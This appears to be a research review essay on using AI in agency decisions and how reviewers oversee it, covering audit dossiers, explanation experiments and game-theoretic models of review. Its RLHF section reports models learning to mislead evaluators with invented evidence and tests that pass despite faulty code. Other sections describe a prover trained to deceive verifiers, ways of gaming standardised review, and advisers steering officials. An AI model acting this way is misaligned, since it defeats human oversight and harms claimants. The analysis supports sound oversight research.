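The evidence would come from a "Model and System Dossier", which would join the official record whenever an agency relied on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases. For the benefits office, it would include:

- what the software decides, whether an official reviews every output, and how often officials in fact overrule it;
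- the data behind it, with known gaps;
- its error rates, broken down by type of claim and group of claimants;
- attempts to make it fail, and what the agency did about the failures;
- a plan for spotting a decline in accuracy, and a log of every change;
- the names of the officials responsible, and any limits the vendor puts on disclosure.

The requirements would be lighter for low-stakes systems. Software that sorts the incoming mail would need very little.

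A dossier can quickly go out of date because a vendor can retrain a model without changing the written rules. Caputo therefore adds a requirement that material changes trigger a new review. A change would be material if, for example, it moved the approval rate by more than a preset threshold, altered which factors drive the results, or made the software less accurate for one group. The agency would then have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect. If a change to the model amounted to a change in the rule itself, the agency would have to follow the usual procedure for amending rules.

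One alternative is to make the agency explain each decision, as courts do now. In 2025 Caputo himself suggested that AI systems used in governance should give reasons, much as agencies must. The 2026 article argues that explanations are a poor basis for review. An explanation written afterwards may have little to do with what drove the output, and a persuasive one shows only that the agency can write a convincing account. An audit tests what the software does. If the software wrongly refuses one seasonal worker in ten, a test on old claims can reveal that, even if each refusal letter sounds sensible.

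In the 2007 model's terms, an audit makes hidden effort visible. That should reduce the distortion, but only for work the audit standard covers. An auditor can count tests more easily than they can judge whether the engineers chose the right ones, so some work will remain hidden, and agencies will still neglect it.

Caputo's scheme might also help reviewers insist on more. If a court compares each proposal with the default, it has to accept anything slightly better. A standard written into law would let it reject a decent system because the agency didn't do the required work. But Caputo's courts would only become more skeptical of such a system, so the threat of rejection would be weaker than if they had to reject it.

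Challengers would keep the right to point to specific flaws, such as a bias the tests had missed. This right matters because a passed audit is better evidence of the agency's effort than of its aims. An agency could carefully document a system that refuses too many people, although Caputo would also require it to state value judgments, such as which error rates it tolerates.

### How procedures pile up

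Hard look review began as a way to make agencies think, but it became one of many procedures they had to complete before acting, as Bagley (2019) describes in *The Procedure Fetish*. The 1946 Act required only notice of a proposed rule, a chance to comment and a concise statement of the rule's purpose. In the following decades, courts required agencies to disclose their evidence and answer every comment that a judge might later think important. Congress and presidents added laws on open records and paperwork, a White House review of costs and benefits, and separate analyses of the effects on small businesses and local governments. Bagley compares these accumulated requirements to sediment that can divert a river or dam it.

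Requirements that look reasonable alone can together make the agency give up on a proposal. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the agency is left with 2 from an unreviewed proposal, that the default is worth 1 to it, and that each requirement reduces its payoff from the proposal by 0.3. With three requirements the agency still gets 1.1, so it goes ahead. A fourth would leave it with 0.8, so it gives up, and whoever added that requirement may never learn that it stopped the proposal.

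Procedures cause delay as well as costing money. Each one needs the attention of a few overworked managers, so even small tasks create long delays, which give opponents time to lobby or wait for an election. Bagley cites research finding that about one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. Agencies respond by avoiding projects likely to end in court, since they rarely have to justify inaction, and by spending heavily to protect the rest, whether or not that is the best use of the money.

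There is some evidence against this account. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal rules over several decades and found that agencies still issued many of them fairly quickly. Bagley answers that the complaint concerns the most important rules, not routine ones, and that agencies may replace one strong rule with several weak ones. This objection to counting rules is fair, but it doesn't show how much regulation the procedures have prevented. Bagley acknowledges that procedures bring benefits and that there is little good evidence on how most of them affect the balance.

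Caputo accepts much of this criticism, and complains in the 2026 article that changing a single number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo answers that one audit can serve many decisions. If an audit costs $200,000 and the software handles 100,000 claims a year, the audit adds $2 to the cost of each claim. With a million claims, it adds 20 cents. A court that examined each explanation separately could not spread its costs this way.

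The saving shrinks if the software keeps changing. Four material changes a year, each needing as much work as the original audit, would bring the cost to $10 per claim on 100,000 claims. Caputo says the proposal would be proved wrong if audit costs rose in step with the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then be just another layer of procedure. Nobody has yet run the scheme, so it isn't known whether costs would rise this way.

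Bagley's point about inaction also applies here. The agency would need a dossier for its software but not for the claims that caseworkers decide by hand. If caseworkers are wrong 10 percent of the time and the software 5 percent, an audit that delays the software by a year doubles that year's wrong decisions. A fair standard would at least require measuring the caseworkers' error rate too.

### When insiders learn what passes

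Predictability is usually a virtue in a conditional reviewer, because an agency will not make an effort unless it knows what will earn approval. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) examines the danger of that predictability. To make AI defensible in government, officials have to turn vague law into fixed criteria that give the same answer every time. A later government with worse intentions inherits those criteria. It can submit a plan, see whether the review passes or flags it, revise it and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface".

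Human officials make this kind of search harder. A leader who wants a tax office to harass opponents needs many people to bend the rules in the same way, and some of them will refuse, stall or talk to the press. Automated review removes much of that resistance.

The basic calculation is about repeated attempts. Suppose one version of an abusive plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing review and lasting long enough to do damage. A government that can try 50 versions at one decision point succeeds there about 5 percent of the time. If it can do so at 20 independent points, the chance of at least one success is

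1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 63 percent. In practice a trick that works in one office may work in others that use the same software, which would make matters worse.

For the main results, Peterson simplifies this to a probability of

1 − exp(−(μ + η*xs*)),

where *x* is how widely the government uses automated review, *s* is how standardised the review is, μ is the risk that exists anyway and η reflects how weak the safeguards are. Scale and standardisation multiply each other. A rigid test in one small office gives an abusive government little to work with, and so does a sprawling system whose answers vary from one official to the next.

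Standardisation also has a benefit, because clear records make open lawbreaking easier to catch. Peterson assumes that this benefit is large at first and then tapers off. Suppose that open abuse succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − *s*)², that η*x* = 0.5 and that μ = 0. With no standardisation, an abusive government succeeds in one way or the other 50 percent of the time. This falls to a minimum of about 32 percent at *s* = 0.55, then rises to 39 percent with full standardisation, when all the remaining abuse is of the kind that passes review.

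These numbers are only illustrative. Peterson offers no measurements, and governments may never standardise enough to reach the turning point. Clearer criteria may also shrink the grey area that abusers exploit, and Peterson shows that if it shrinks fast enough, further standardisation is no longer dangerous.

The model is still a useful check on deference to audit. Caputo wants a consistent framework across government so that agencies can learn from one another and reuse evaluations. The same consistency would help a government learn how to pass them, and a government with that aim would have good reason to work hard and produce an excellent dossier.

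Peterson doesn't recommend less auditing. In the model, records that help outsiders see what an agency did only reduce the risk, while the increase comes from fixed approval criteria that insiders can learn. The proposed safeguards address the risk from these criteria by limiting how many versions anyone can submit, separating the people who run the tests from those who deploy the system, and making it quick to reverse a harmful decision that has passed. In the example, cutting the number of attempts at each point from 50 to 5 reduces the chance of success from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

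A benefits office could apply this by publishing its audit results in full while allowing only a few test runs for each version of the software. Limiting test runs would also hinder an honest agency, which uses them to find out why its software is failing.

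## When a convincing justification costs nothing to produce

An official who approves a refusal of benefits only if it comes with good written reasons is a conditional reviewer. This rule works as long as bad decisions are harder to defend than good ones. A caseworker who wants to refuse a valid claim has to explain away the evidence in the file, which takes time and may fail. But an AI language model can write a clear, confident page defending either decision within seconds.

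The worry about this rests on three premises:

1. Written reasons help a reviewer only if good decisions are easier to justify than bad ones.
2. Language models write convincing reasons for good and bad decisions alike, at almost no cost.
3. Reviewers go on treating convincing reasons as a sign of a good decision.

If all three are true, a reviewer who approves every well-argued decision ends up approving everything. That reviewer has become deferential without changing their rule, and may not notice.

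Suppose that 15 percent of the software's proposals are wrong, that caseworkers deciding by hand are wrong 10 percent of the time, and that a reversal costs the agency $20. A convincing memo takes $8 of staff time if the proposal is right and $30 if it is wrong, so the agency writes memos only for correct proposals. The official approves those and sends the others to the caseworkers' queue, and 1.5 percent of all claims end in a wrong decision. If the software then writes the memos for 5 cents each, every proposal arrives with one. If the official still approves every proposal that has a convincing memo, 15 percent of decisions are wrong.

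An official who understood what had happened would overturn everything, because the queue now makes fewer errors than the software. Ten percent of decisions would then be wrong. (If only 5 percent of proposals were wrong, the same official would rightly approve everything.) Convincing reasons that are easy to produce therefore worsen even an alert reviewer's decisions, but they lead to unwarranted deference only if reviewers fail to adjust. Whether reviewers adjust is a psychological question that experiments can test.

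The premise about the effort of producing a justification is also a little too narrow. Stephenson showed that a record can inform a reviewer even if it takes the same effort to produce for every proposal. And some effort, such as matching a claim against wage records, improves the decision and is worth rewarding however easy prose becomes to produce. Easily produced prose does harm when a reviewer has been relying on the quality of the memo as a sign that such work was done.

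### Polish, faithfulness and checkability

A reviewer who asks for an explanation might be responding to any of three properties:

- Polish is the length, fluency and confidence of the text.
- Faithfulness is whether the text describes how the system actually reached its decision.
- Checkability is whether the text points to evidence that the reviewer can verify independently, with less work than deciding the case afresh.

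An explanation can be faithful to how the software reached its decision without the decision being right, and vice versa. Suppose the software refuses a claim and explains that the worker quit her job, citing a letter from her employer. The explanation may be faithful and the refusal still wrong, because the letter was about another worker with the same name. Or the software may have based the refusal on her postcode and found the letter afterwards. The official can then confirm that this refusal is right, but would be unwise to assume the next one is right too.

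Faithfulness is hard to judge by reading. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, point out that a language model produces its recommendation and its rationale the same way, by generating likely text. This supports Caputo's warning that an explanation may not reflect what drove the output. An official reading a single memo can check its references, but has no comparable way to check whether it reflects how the software reached its recommendation.

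### Experiments with fluent reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain income. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right in roughly 67 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the task and the style, and it explained its wrong predictions as readily as its right ones.

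People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. In the explanation groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, and explanations make people follow it 5 points more often whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by

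0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points.

A study of this size could easily miss that. The comparison between right and wrong predictions matters more, although Marusich and colleagues describe it as exploratory. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to ignore it, but those who also read reasons were worse at this.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations with the same content in different forms. The analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was right 73 percent of the time. One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw how much each fact about the student had counted in the AI's answer, through colours in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph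 of text.

When the AI disagreed with them, people who read the paragraph had 6.5 times the odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with people who saw no explanation. The odds were 4.9 times as high for people who saw the bar chart, and the colours made no significant difference. These estimates are very imprecise (the one for the paragraph could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22), but the same information persuaded people more in some forms than in others.

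| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Read text, had experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Read text, had no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |

A perfect reviewer would have 100 percent in the first column and 0 in the second. The people in the last row switched about as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so the paragraph barely helped them tell the two apart. Spillner and colleagues didn't test these subgroup differences formally.

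One explanation also contained a hidden instruction telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people who received it missed it. The test was rather unfair, because the instruction appeared on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. That is a sensible way to save time, but explanations then get the least scrutiny when the reviewer and the software have made the same mistake.

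### The Harvard field experiment

Lane and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, to test how written rationales affected people doing real screening work. In 2024, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a health equity contest and decided which should advance. They worked alone, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

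Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on an objective criterion, the rationale made no difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, the rationale made them follow it 12 percentage points more often, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. This is probably because screeners can see for themselves whether an entry meets a factual requirement, but whether an idea is promising enough is harder to check, so a confident paragraph has more influence.

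Following the AI more closely would improve decisions if the AI were right. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which reports 3,002 decisions from the experiment, Lane and colleagues found that people made better decisions with either kind of AI help than alone, but that adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the paper, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

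The rationales do not seem to have raised overall agreement, however. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports roughly 75 percent agreement with GPT-4 both with and without a rationale, compared with 54 percent among screeners who saw no AI output. Most of the deference therefore came from seeing a recommendation at all. The rationales mainly affected which recommendations screeners followed, and made them more willing to reject. In a benefits office, a shift toward rejection is more worrying than one toward approval, because a wrong rejection can leave someone without rent money.

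### Reading the reasons instead of the file

Reasons might fail to expose errors because people read them instead of looking at the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports eye-tracking evidence that explanations drew users' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Users liked the explanations but did not accept more of the AI's advice, so an explanation can keep people from checking even when it does not persuade them.

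*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the benefit must have come from cases where the advice was right. That might satisfy an agency that wants reviewers to make better use of good software, but it would not help an agency that relies on them to catch errors.

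Having another model do the review may not solve the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models tried to predict another model's output. They were right 35.8 percent of the time with no explanation, and 39.2 percent of the time with numerical explanations, performance figures and a written narrative. That gain could easily be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92.

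### When reviewers would rather not know

A faithful explanation can reveal drift that a polished one would hide. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the profit-maximising recommendation.

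But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or when the demographic details were hidden. A benefits agency that rewards its officials for savings could find that they too want to know what the software recommends but not why.

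Chan also found that people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate. Publishing faithful explanations is therefore not enough to get reviewers to use them.

### What training on human approval rewards

When developers train a language model on human approval, they often train a second model to predict people's judgments and use its predictions as rewards. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

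Let *r* be the share of outputs that are right, *u* the chance that a person approves a right output, and *w* the chance that they approve a wrong one. The approval rate is

*ru* + (1 − *r*)*w*.

Training can raise the approval rate by making more outputs right, but also by making wrong outputs more convincing. Suppose half of the outputs are right (*r*), and people approve 90 percent of right outputs (*u*) and 50 percent of wrong ones (*w*). One extra point of *r* then adds *u* − *w*, or 0.4 points of approval, while one extra point of *w* adds 1 − *r*, or 0.5 points. On hard tasks, correctness may also be much harder to improve than persuasiveness. If *w* rises from 50 to 70 percent and nothing else changes, approval rises from 70 to 80 percent, and a developer who tracks only approval would think the model had improved.

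Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Without being instructed to mislead, the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

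The models in that experiment were far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had little time. Later studies support parts of the result but didn't repeat the training. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. If that holds generally, the problem is worse than the argument assumes, since a wrong answer would be easier to defend than a right one because a writer who doesn't have to stick to the facts can choose whichever claims sound best.

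MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes management consultants who tried to validate a model's business recommendations. The model responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of unrequested data. Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 try harder to persuade when challenged. The study can't show that approval training caused this behaviour, but it suggests that an official who doubts a memo will learn little by asking the software to defend it.

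Persuasion also has limits. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, the most persuasive text did not increase reliance. Reviewers who know the subject also seem harder to mislead.

### Reviewers who can use the reasons

Most experiments on explanations use people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them tested novices. Interventions meant to improve how well people do this had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

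DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study that compared how lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from images. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with a written explanation and 14.6 percent with the answer alone. When it was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 percent. If these figures are percentage-point changes from unaided accuracy, an AI with written explanations helps lay people only if it is right more than about 61 percent of the time. Vague explanations give a reader the least to check. Yet non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

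The physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Seeing written reasons made them no more accurate than seeing the answer alone, but their confidence better predicted whether they were right. That could be useful in an office where officials can pass difficult files to a colleague.

Explanations make some specialists more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists did better with explanations than with predictions alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to one of four groups: no AI help, a diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The step-by-step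 group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given only a diagnosis.

Part of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and on 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. On cases where the diagnoses and explanations were equally correct in every format, the reasons had no significant effect, though Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered more.

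The figures on errors are more encouraging. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons, much the same as when it came with none. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first choice between 63 and 80 percent of the time. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group rested on faulty reasons, so a radiologist who worked through the steps had a chance of finding the fault, whereas a lay reader would have lacked the knowledge to see it.

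### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

The radiologists' results fit the common reply to the argument that explanations help when they make checking easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's work on a reading task by doing the task themselves or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people simply accepted the AI's answer. Researcher Helena Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

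The same idea can reduce errors at the benefits office. Suppose each memo must cite the record it relies on, and the official can look that record up in a minute. The software can invent a citation at no cost, but an invented citation usually fails the lookup. Of the correct proposals, 95 percent pass, and of the wrong ones, 20 percent do. If the official approves the proposals that pass and sends the rest to the queue, about 4.6 percent of decisions are wrong. That is worse than the 1.5 percent when staff wrote the memos, but much better than the 15 percent that results from trusting the prose, and each memo still costs only 5 cents.

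This works only if the official does look. An official who approves any memo with plenty of citations has gone back to rewarding polish.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also make checkability part of the training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. The method has three steps:

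1. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, trains in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

Retraining the verifier keeps *w*, the chance that a wrong solution passes, low in the approval formula. The helpful prover can then do well only by writing correct solutions that a weaker model can follow. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which the developer must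 keep out of use.

A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to make its solutions easy to check, but its solutions were harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them as they did with less optimised solutions. A developer who sells accuracy has a reason to skip the extra training unless customers, or the reviewers they employ, insist on solutions they can check.

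The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. A benefits agency could use past claims settled on appeal, but people appeal only some decisions, so those claims may not resemble the rest. Dates, wages and hours worked would suit this kind of training. The question of whether a worker had a good enough reason to quit is closer to the subjective criteria in the Harvard experiment, where written rationales influenced screeners the most and screeners had the least to check them against.

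## Reviewing the process or judging the decision itself

An official who looks up the records behind a memo can judge the decision itself as well as the care that went into it. Turner calls this substantive review. In the earlier model's procedural review, the official sees the log but never the amount. Seeing the amount may not be a pure gain, even though the official could always ignore it, because the agency knows what the official will see. In Turner's second model, the agency may change its proposals to avoid a reversal.

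### What the agency proposes when the official sees the amount

The parties, their aims and the three possible states are the same as before. A case calls for 0, 1 or θ, and the official wants β less than the agency does.

If the agency always proposes what the case calls for, the amount tells the official what the claimant needs. The official upholds an award of 0, because overturning it would also lead to 0. Upholding an award of 1 misses the official's target by β, and overturning it misses by 1 − β and throws away any precision that the agency's effort achieved. The official therefore upholds an award of 1 if

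β ≤ (1 + V(0) − V(*e*)) / 2,

and, by the same reasoning, an award of θ if

β ≤ (θ² + V(0) − V(*e*)) / 2θ.

In the worked example, the neediest claimants need $300, and high effort cuts the error variance from 0.9 to 0.3. The limit for a $100 award is 0.5 after low effort and 0.8 after high effort. For a $300 award, the limits are 1.5 and 1.6.

When the gap is below the limit for a $100 award, the agency proposes the truth in every case.

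When the gap is between the two limits, the official would uphold an honest $300 award but overturn an honest $100 one, leaving the $100 claimant with nothing and the agency with the penalty for a reversal. The agency does better to disguise the $100 case. If θ is more than 2, as it is here, the agency proposes nothing for these claimants, because $0 is closer to $100 than $300 is. Turner calls this obfuscating to appease.

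If θ is less than 2, the large award is closer, so the agency exaggerates the claimant's need. This works only if the official still upholds large awards while knowing that some are inflated, which requires

p1/(p1 + pθ) ≤ (θ(θ − 2β) + V(0) − V(*e*)) / 2θ(θ − 1).

The left side is the share of large awards that are inflated. Suppose the neediest claimants need $180, the gap is 0.6 and the agency has chosen low effort. The official then tolerates inflation in up to 37.5 percent of large awards. If $100 cases are more common than that, the agency exaggerates only some of them, and the official overturns some large awards.

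When the gap is above the limit for a large award, the official would overturn any award, so the agency proposes no awards.

The limits depend on the agency's effort, so it can gain more freedom to propose what it thinks is right by working carefully. The table shows how this affects the agency's effort in the worked example.

| Preference gap | Proposals after low effort | Proposals after high effort | Highest effort cost at which the agency works hard |
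|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | truthful | truthful | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | nothing for $100 cases | truthful | 0.9 |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | nothing for $100 cases | nothing for $100 cases | 0.6 |
| 1.5 to 1.6 | nothing for anyone | nothing for $100 cases | 2.4 |
| above 1.6 | nothing for anyone | nothing for anyone | 0.6 |

With no reviewer, the agency would also accept an effort cost of at most 0.6. A reviewer who judges the content of decisions therefore gives the agency an extra reason to work hard only in the two narrow bands where effort changes what it can get approved.

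### When the official does better not to look

Under procedural review, the official with a gap of 1.3 was a conditional reviewer, and the agency made high effort at a cost of 1. If this official also sees the proposed amount, the agency makes low effort. It proposes nothing for the $100 cases and $300 for the neediest, and the official upholds both proposals regardless of how careful the agency was.

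Showing the official the award removes the threat of reversal that produced the effort. An official who could see only a careless log overturned every award, because many of the hidden awards were probably too generous. But an official who sees a $300 award knows that the claimant is one of the neediest. Upholding that award after careless work loses 1.69 + 0.9 = 2.59, while overturning it loses 2.89 + 0.9 = 3.79, so the official upholds it.

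| Agency's effort cost | Official's loss, seeing effort only | Official's loss, seeing effort and amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| above 2.7 + π | 2.35 | 2.11 |

Judging the decision itself always brings a benefit worth p1(2β − 1) = 0.48 to this official, who would rather pay $100 claimants nothing than pay them in full. When effort costs 1, the official also loses the 0.6 of precision that careful work would have brought, and so is worse off by 0.12 than when reviewing the process. When effort costs 0.5, the agency works hard for its own reasons, so the official keeps both benefits. When effort costs more than 2.7 + π, neither kind of review produces any effort.

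Turner concludes that a reviewer can sometimes benefit from a less transparent institution, one that directs them to review how a decision was made and forbids them to judge the decision itself.

In the example, however, this advice helps only officials with gaps between 1.17 and 1.5 when the effort cost is 1. Everyone else does at least as well by seeing the amount. The advice also depends on the mix of cases. If 40 percent of claimants needed $100 and 40 percent needed nothing, the official with a gap of 1.3 would do slightly better by judging content, losing 1.95 instead of the 1.99 lost by looking only at effort.

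Graded effort is a bigger problem for the argument. When effort can be adjusted in tenths, procedural review, which looks only at effort, leaves this official with a loss of 2.35, and judging content would reduce it to 2.11. The advantage of procedural review therefore depends on the agency being unable to put in slightly less than full effort.

### Reviews that are worse than none

Exaggeration can make a review worse for the official than no review. Suppose again that the neediest need $180 and the gap is 0.6, and that 10 percent of claimants need $100 and 20 percent need $180. The official thinks a claimant who needs $100 should get $40. Without review, that claimant would get $100. With review, the agency asks for $180 and gets it. The official loses 1.42 with review and 1.26 from approving everything unseen. As in the earlier examples, the official couldn't credibly promise to approve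 everything, so someone else would have to take away the official's power to overturn.

This matches the general finding of *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking* (Patty and Turner, 2021), which models an expert making a recommendation that an overseer with different goals can accept or reject. In some situations the prospect of review gives the expert a reason to make bad choices, and the overseer may do better without review. Whether this happens depends on how much the two disagree, how important the decision is and how uncertain the right choice is.

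Turner goes further in the appendix, stating that when the agency exaggerates, a moderately opposed official always does better under procedural review. This is false when effort is so burdensome that the agency makes none under either kind of review. The official then overturns everything under procedural review, and an official who sees the amounts can do the same.

### Judging the system by its answers

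In Turner's model, the official knows what the agency wants and how able it is. But a reviewer is often also trying to learn how good the system is, and uses its decisions as evidence. Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, describe how this can go wrong even if everyone is rational. A reviewer who can't tell which decision was right will reward the decisions that a good agent would usually make. The agent then has a reason to make those decisions even when it knows that another would be better.

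Suppose that in one category, only 10 percent of claims should be granted. A good vendor's software always decides correctly, while a bad vendor's grants half of these claims at random. If the office initially thinks the two kinds of vendor are equally likely, a refusal should raise its estimate that the vendor is good from 50 percent to 64 percent, and a grant should lower it to 17 percent. A good vendor that wants its contract renewed therefore has a reason to refuse even the valid claims, unless the office later learns which claims were valid.

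Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering, and they describe four related distortions:

- Posturing means taking a bold, risky action although the safe one is probably better.
- Persistence means sticking to an earlier choice after the evidence has turned against it.
- Populism means harming an unpopular group more than the public itself would want.
- Political correctness means favouring a sympathetic group more than the public would want.

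A vendor might persist in defending an old eligibility model because replacing it would suggest that the first version was poor. Some remedies for such distortions reduce accountability, for example through longer terms of office or less transparency about individual decisions. Others add an overseer to correct the distortions, though Gersen and Stephenson warn that oversight can make them worse.

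These arguments support hiding some decisions from a reviewer who can't evaluate them. They are much weaker when the reviewer can check whether a decision was right, because the good vendor in the example could then grant valid claims safely.

### Advice from software with different aims

The official in Turner's models must accept either the proposal or the default. A Nevada referee can write a different ruling, so the software's output is only advice. Economists study such advice with models of cheap talk, in which one party knows the facts and sends a message that the other can't verify. Sending the message doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard version in 1982.

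Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, consider an algorithm that advises a human decision maker. They start with a person who responds to advice in a fixed way, such as a loan manager who is told that an applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying and acts as if it were 67 percent. An algorithm that has learned this habit can report 94 percent, and the manager then makes exactly the decision that the algorithm's owner wants. Xu and Dean worry about "accountability laundering", in which the designer controls the outcome while the person remains answerable for it.

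A manager who notices the inflation will discount the reports, the algorithm will then inflate them further, and so on. If the two sides disagree throughout the range of cases, then in any stable outcome the manager learns from the report only that the truth lies within some interval.

For example, suppose claimants need anything from $0 to $1,000, with every amount equally likely, and the software's target payment is always $120 higher than the official's. If the official accepted exact figures, the software would add $120 to each. If the official subtracted $120, the software would add another $120. The most informative advice the official can rely on is whether a claimant needs more or less than $260. The official then pays the midpoint of that range, $130 or $630. For a claimant who needs exactly $260, the software's target is $380, which is equally far from both payments. The target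 is closer to $130 for claimants who need less and closer to $630 for those who need more, so misreporting the range would not bring the payment closer to the target.

In this example each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the disagreement. A disagreement of $10 allows seven intervals and one of $40 allows four. If the disagreement is $250 or more, the official learns nothing from any message.

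Current language models reveal much more information than this. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight of them in the adviser's role, gave them the facts and their payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. A statistical program played the receiver, and no people took part. The messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. They typically gave the true number plus the model's own bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. Instructing the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

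The models with stronger reasoning were capable of strategic vagueness. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory predicted, they stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model. Training for influence might therefore bring this behaviour out. Some evidence points the other way. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which adviser and receiver were both learning algorithms and a substantial amount of information still got through. For now, the cheap-talk result is better read as a warning about software optimised to steer officials than as a description of ordinary models.

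### When the reviewer objects without evidence

In Turner's model, the agency anticipates the reviewer's objection. A language model can also give way after the objection arrives. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this with models playing an auditor, using twelve combinations of model and reasoning level. The objections from colleagues and clients were scripted, and there were no human participants.

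Each model read a company's figures and estimated how much the company should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In every case, management had recorded less than the audit team expected. The model then received a message that someone thought its estimate was too high or too low. The message included a request to reconsider but no new information.

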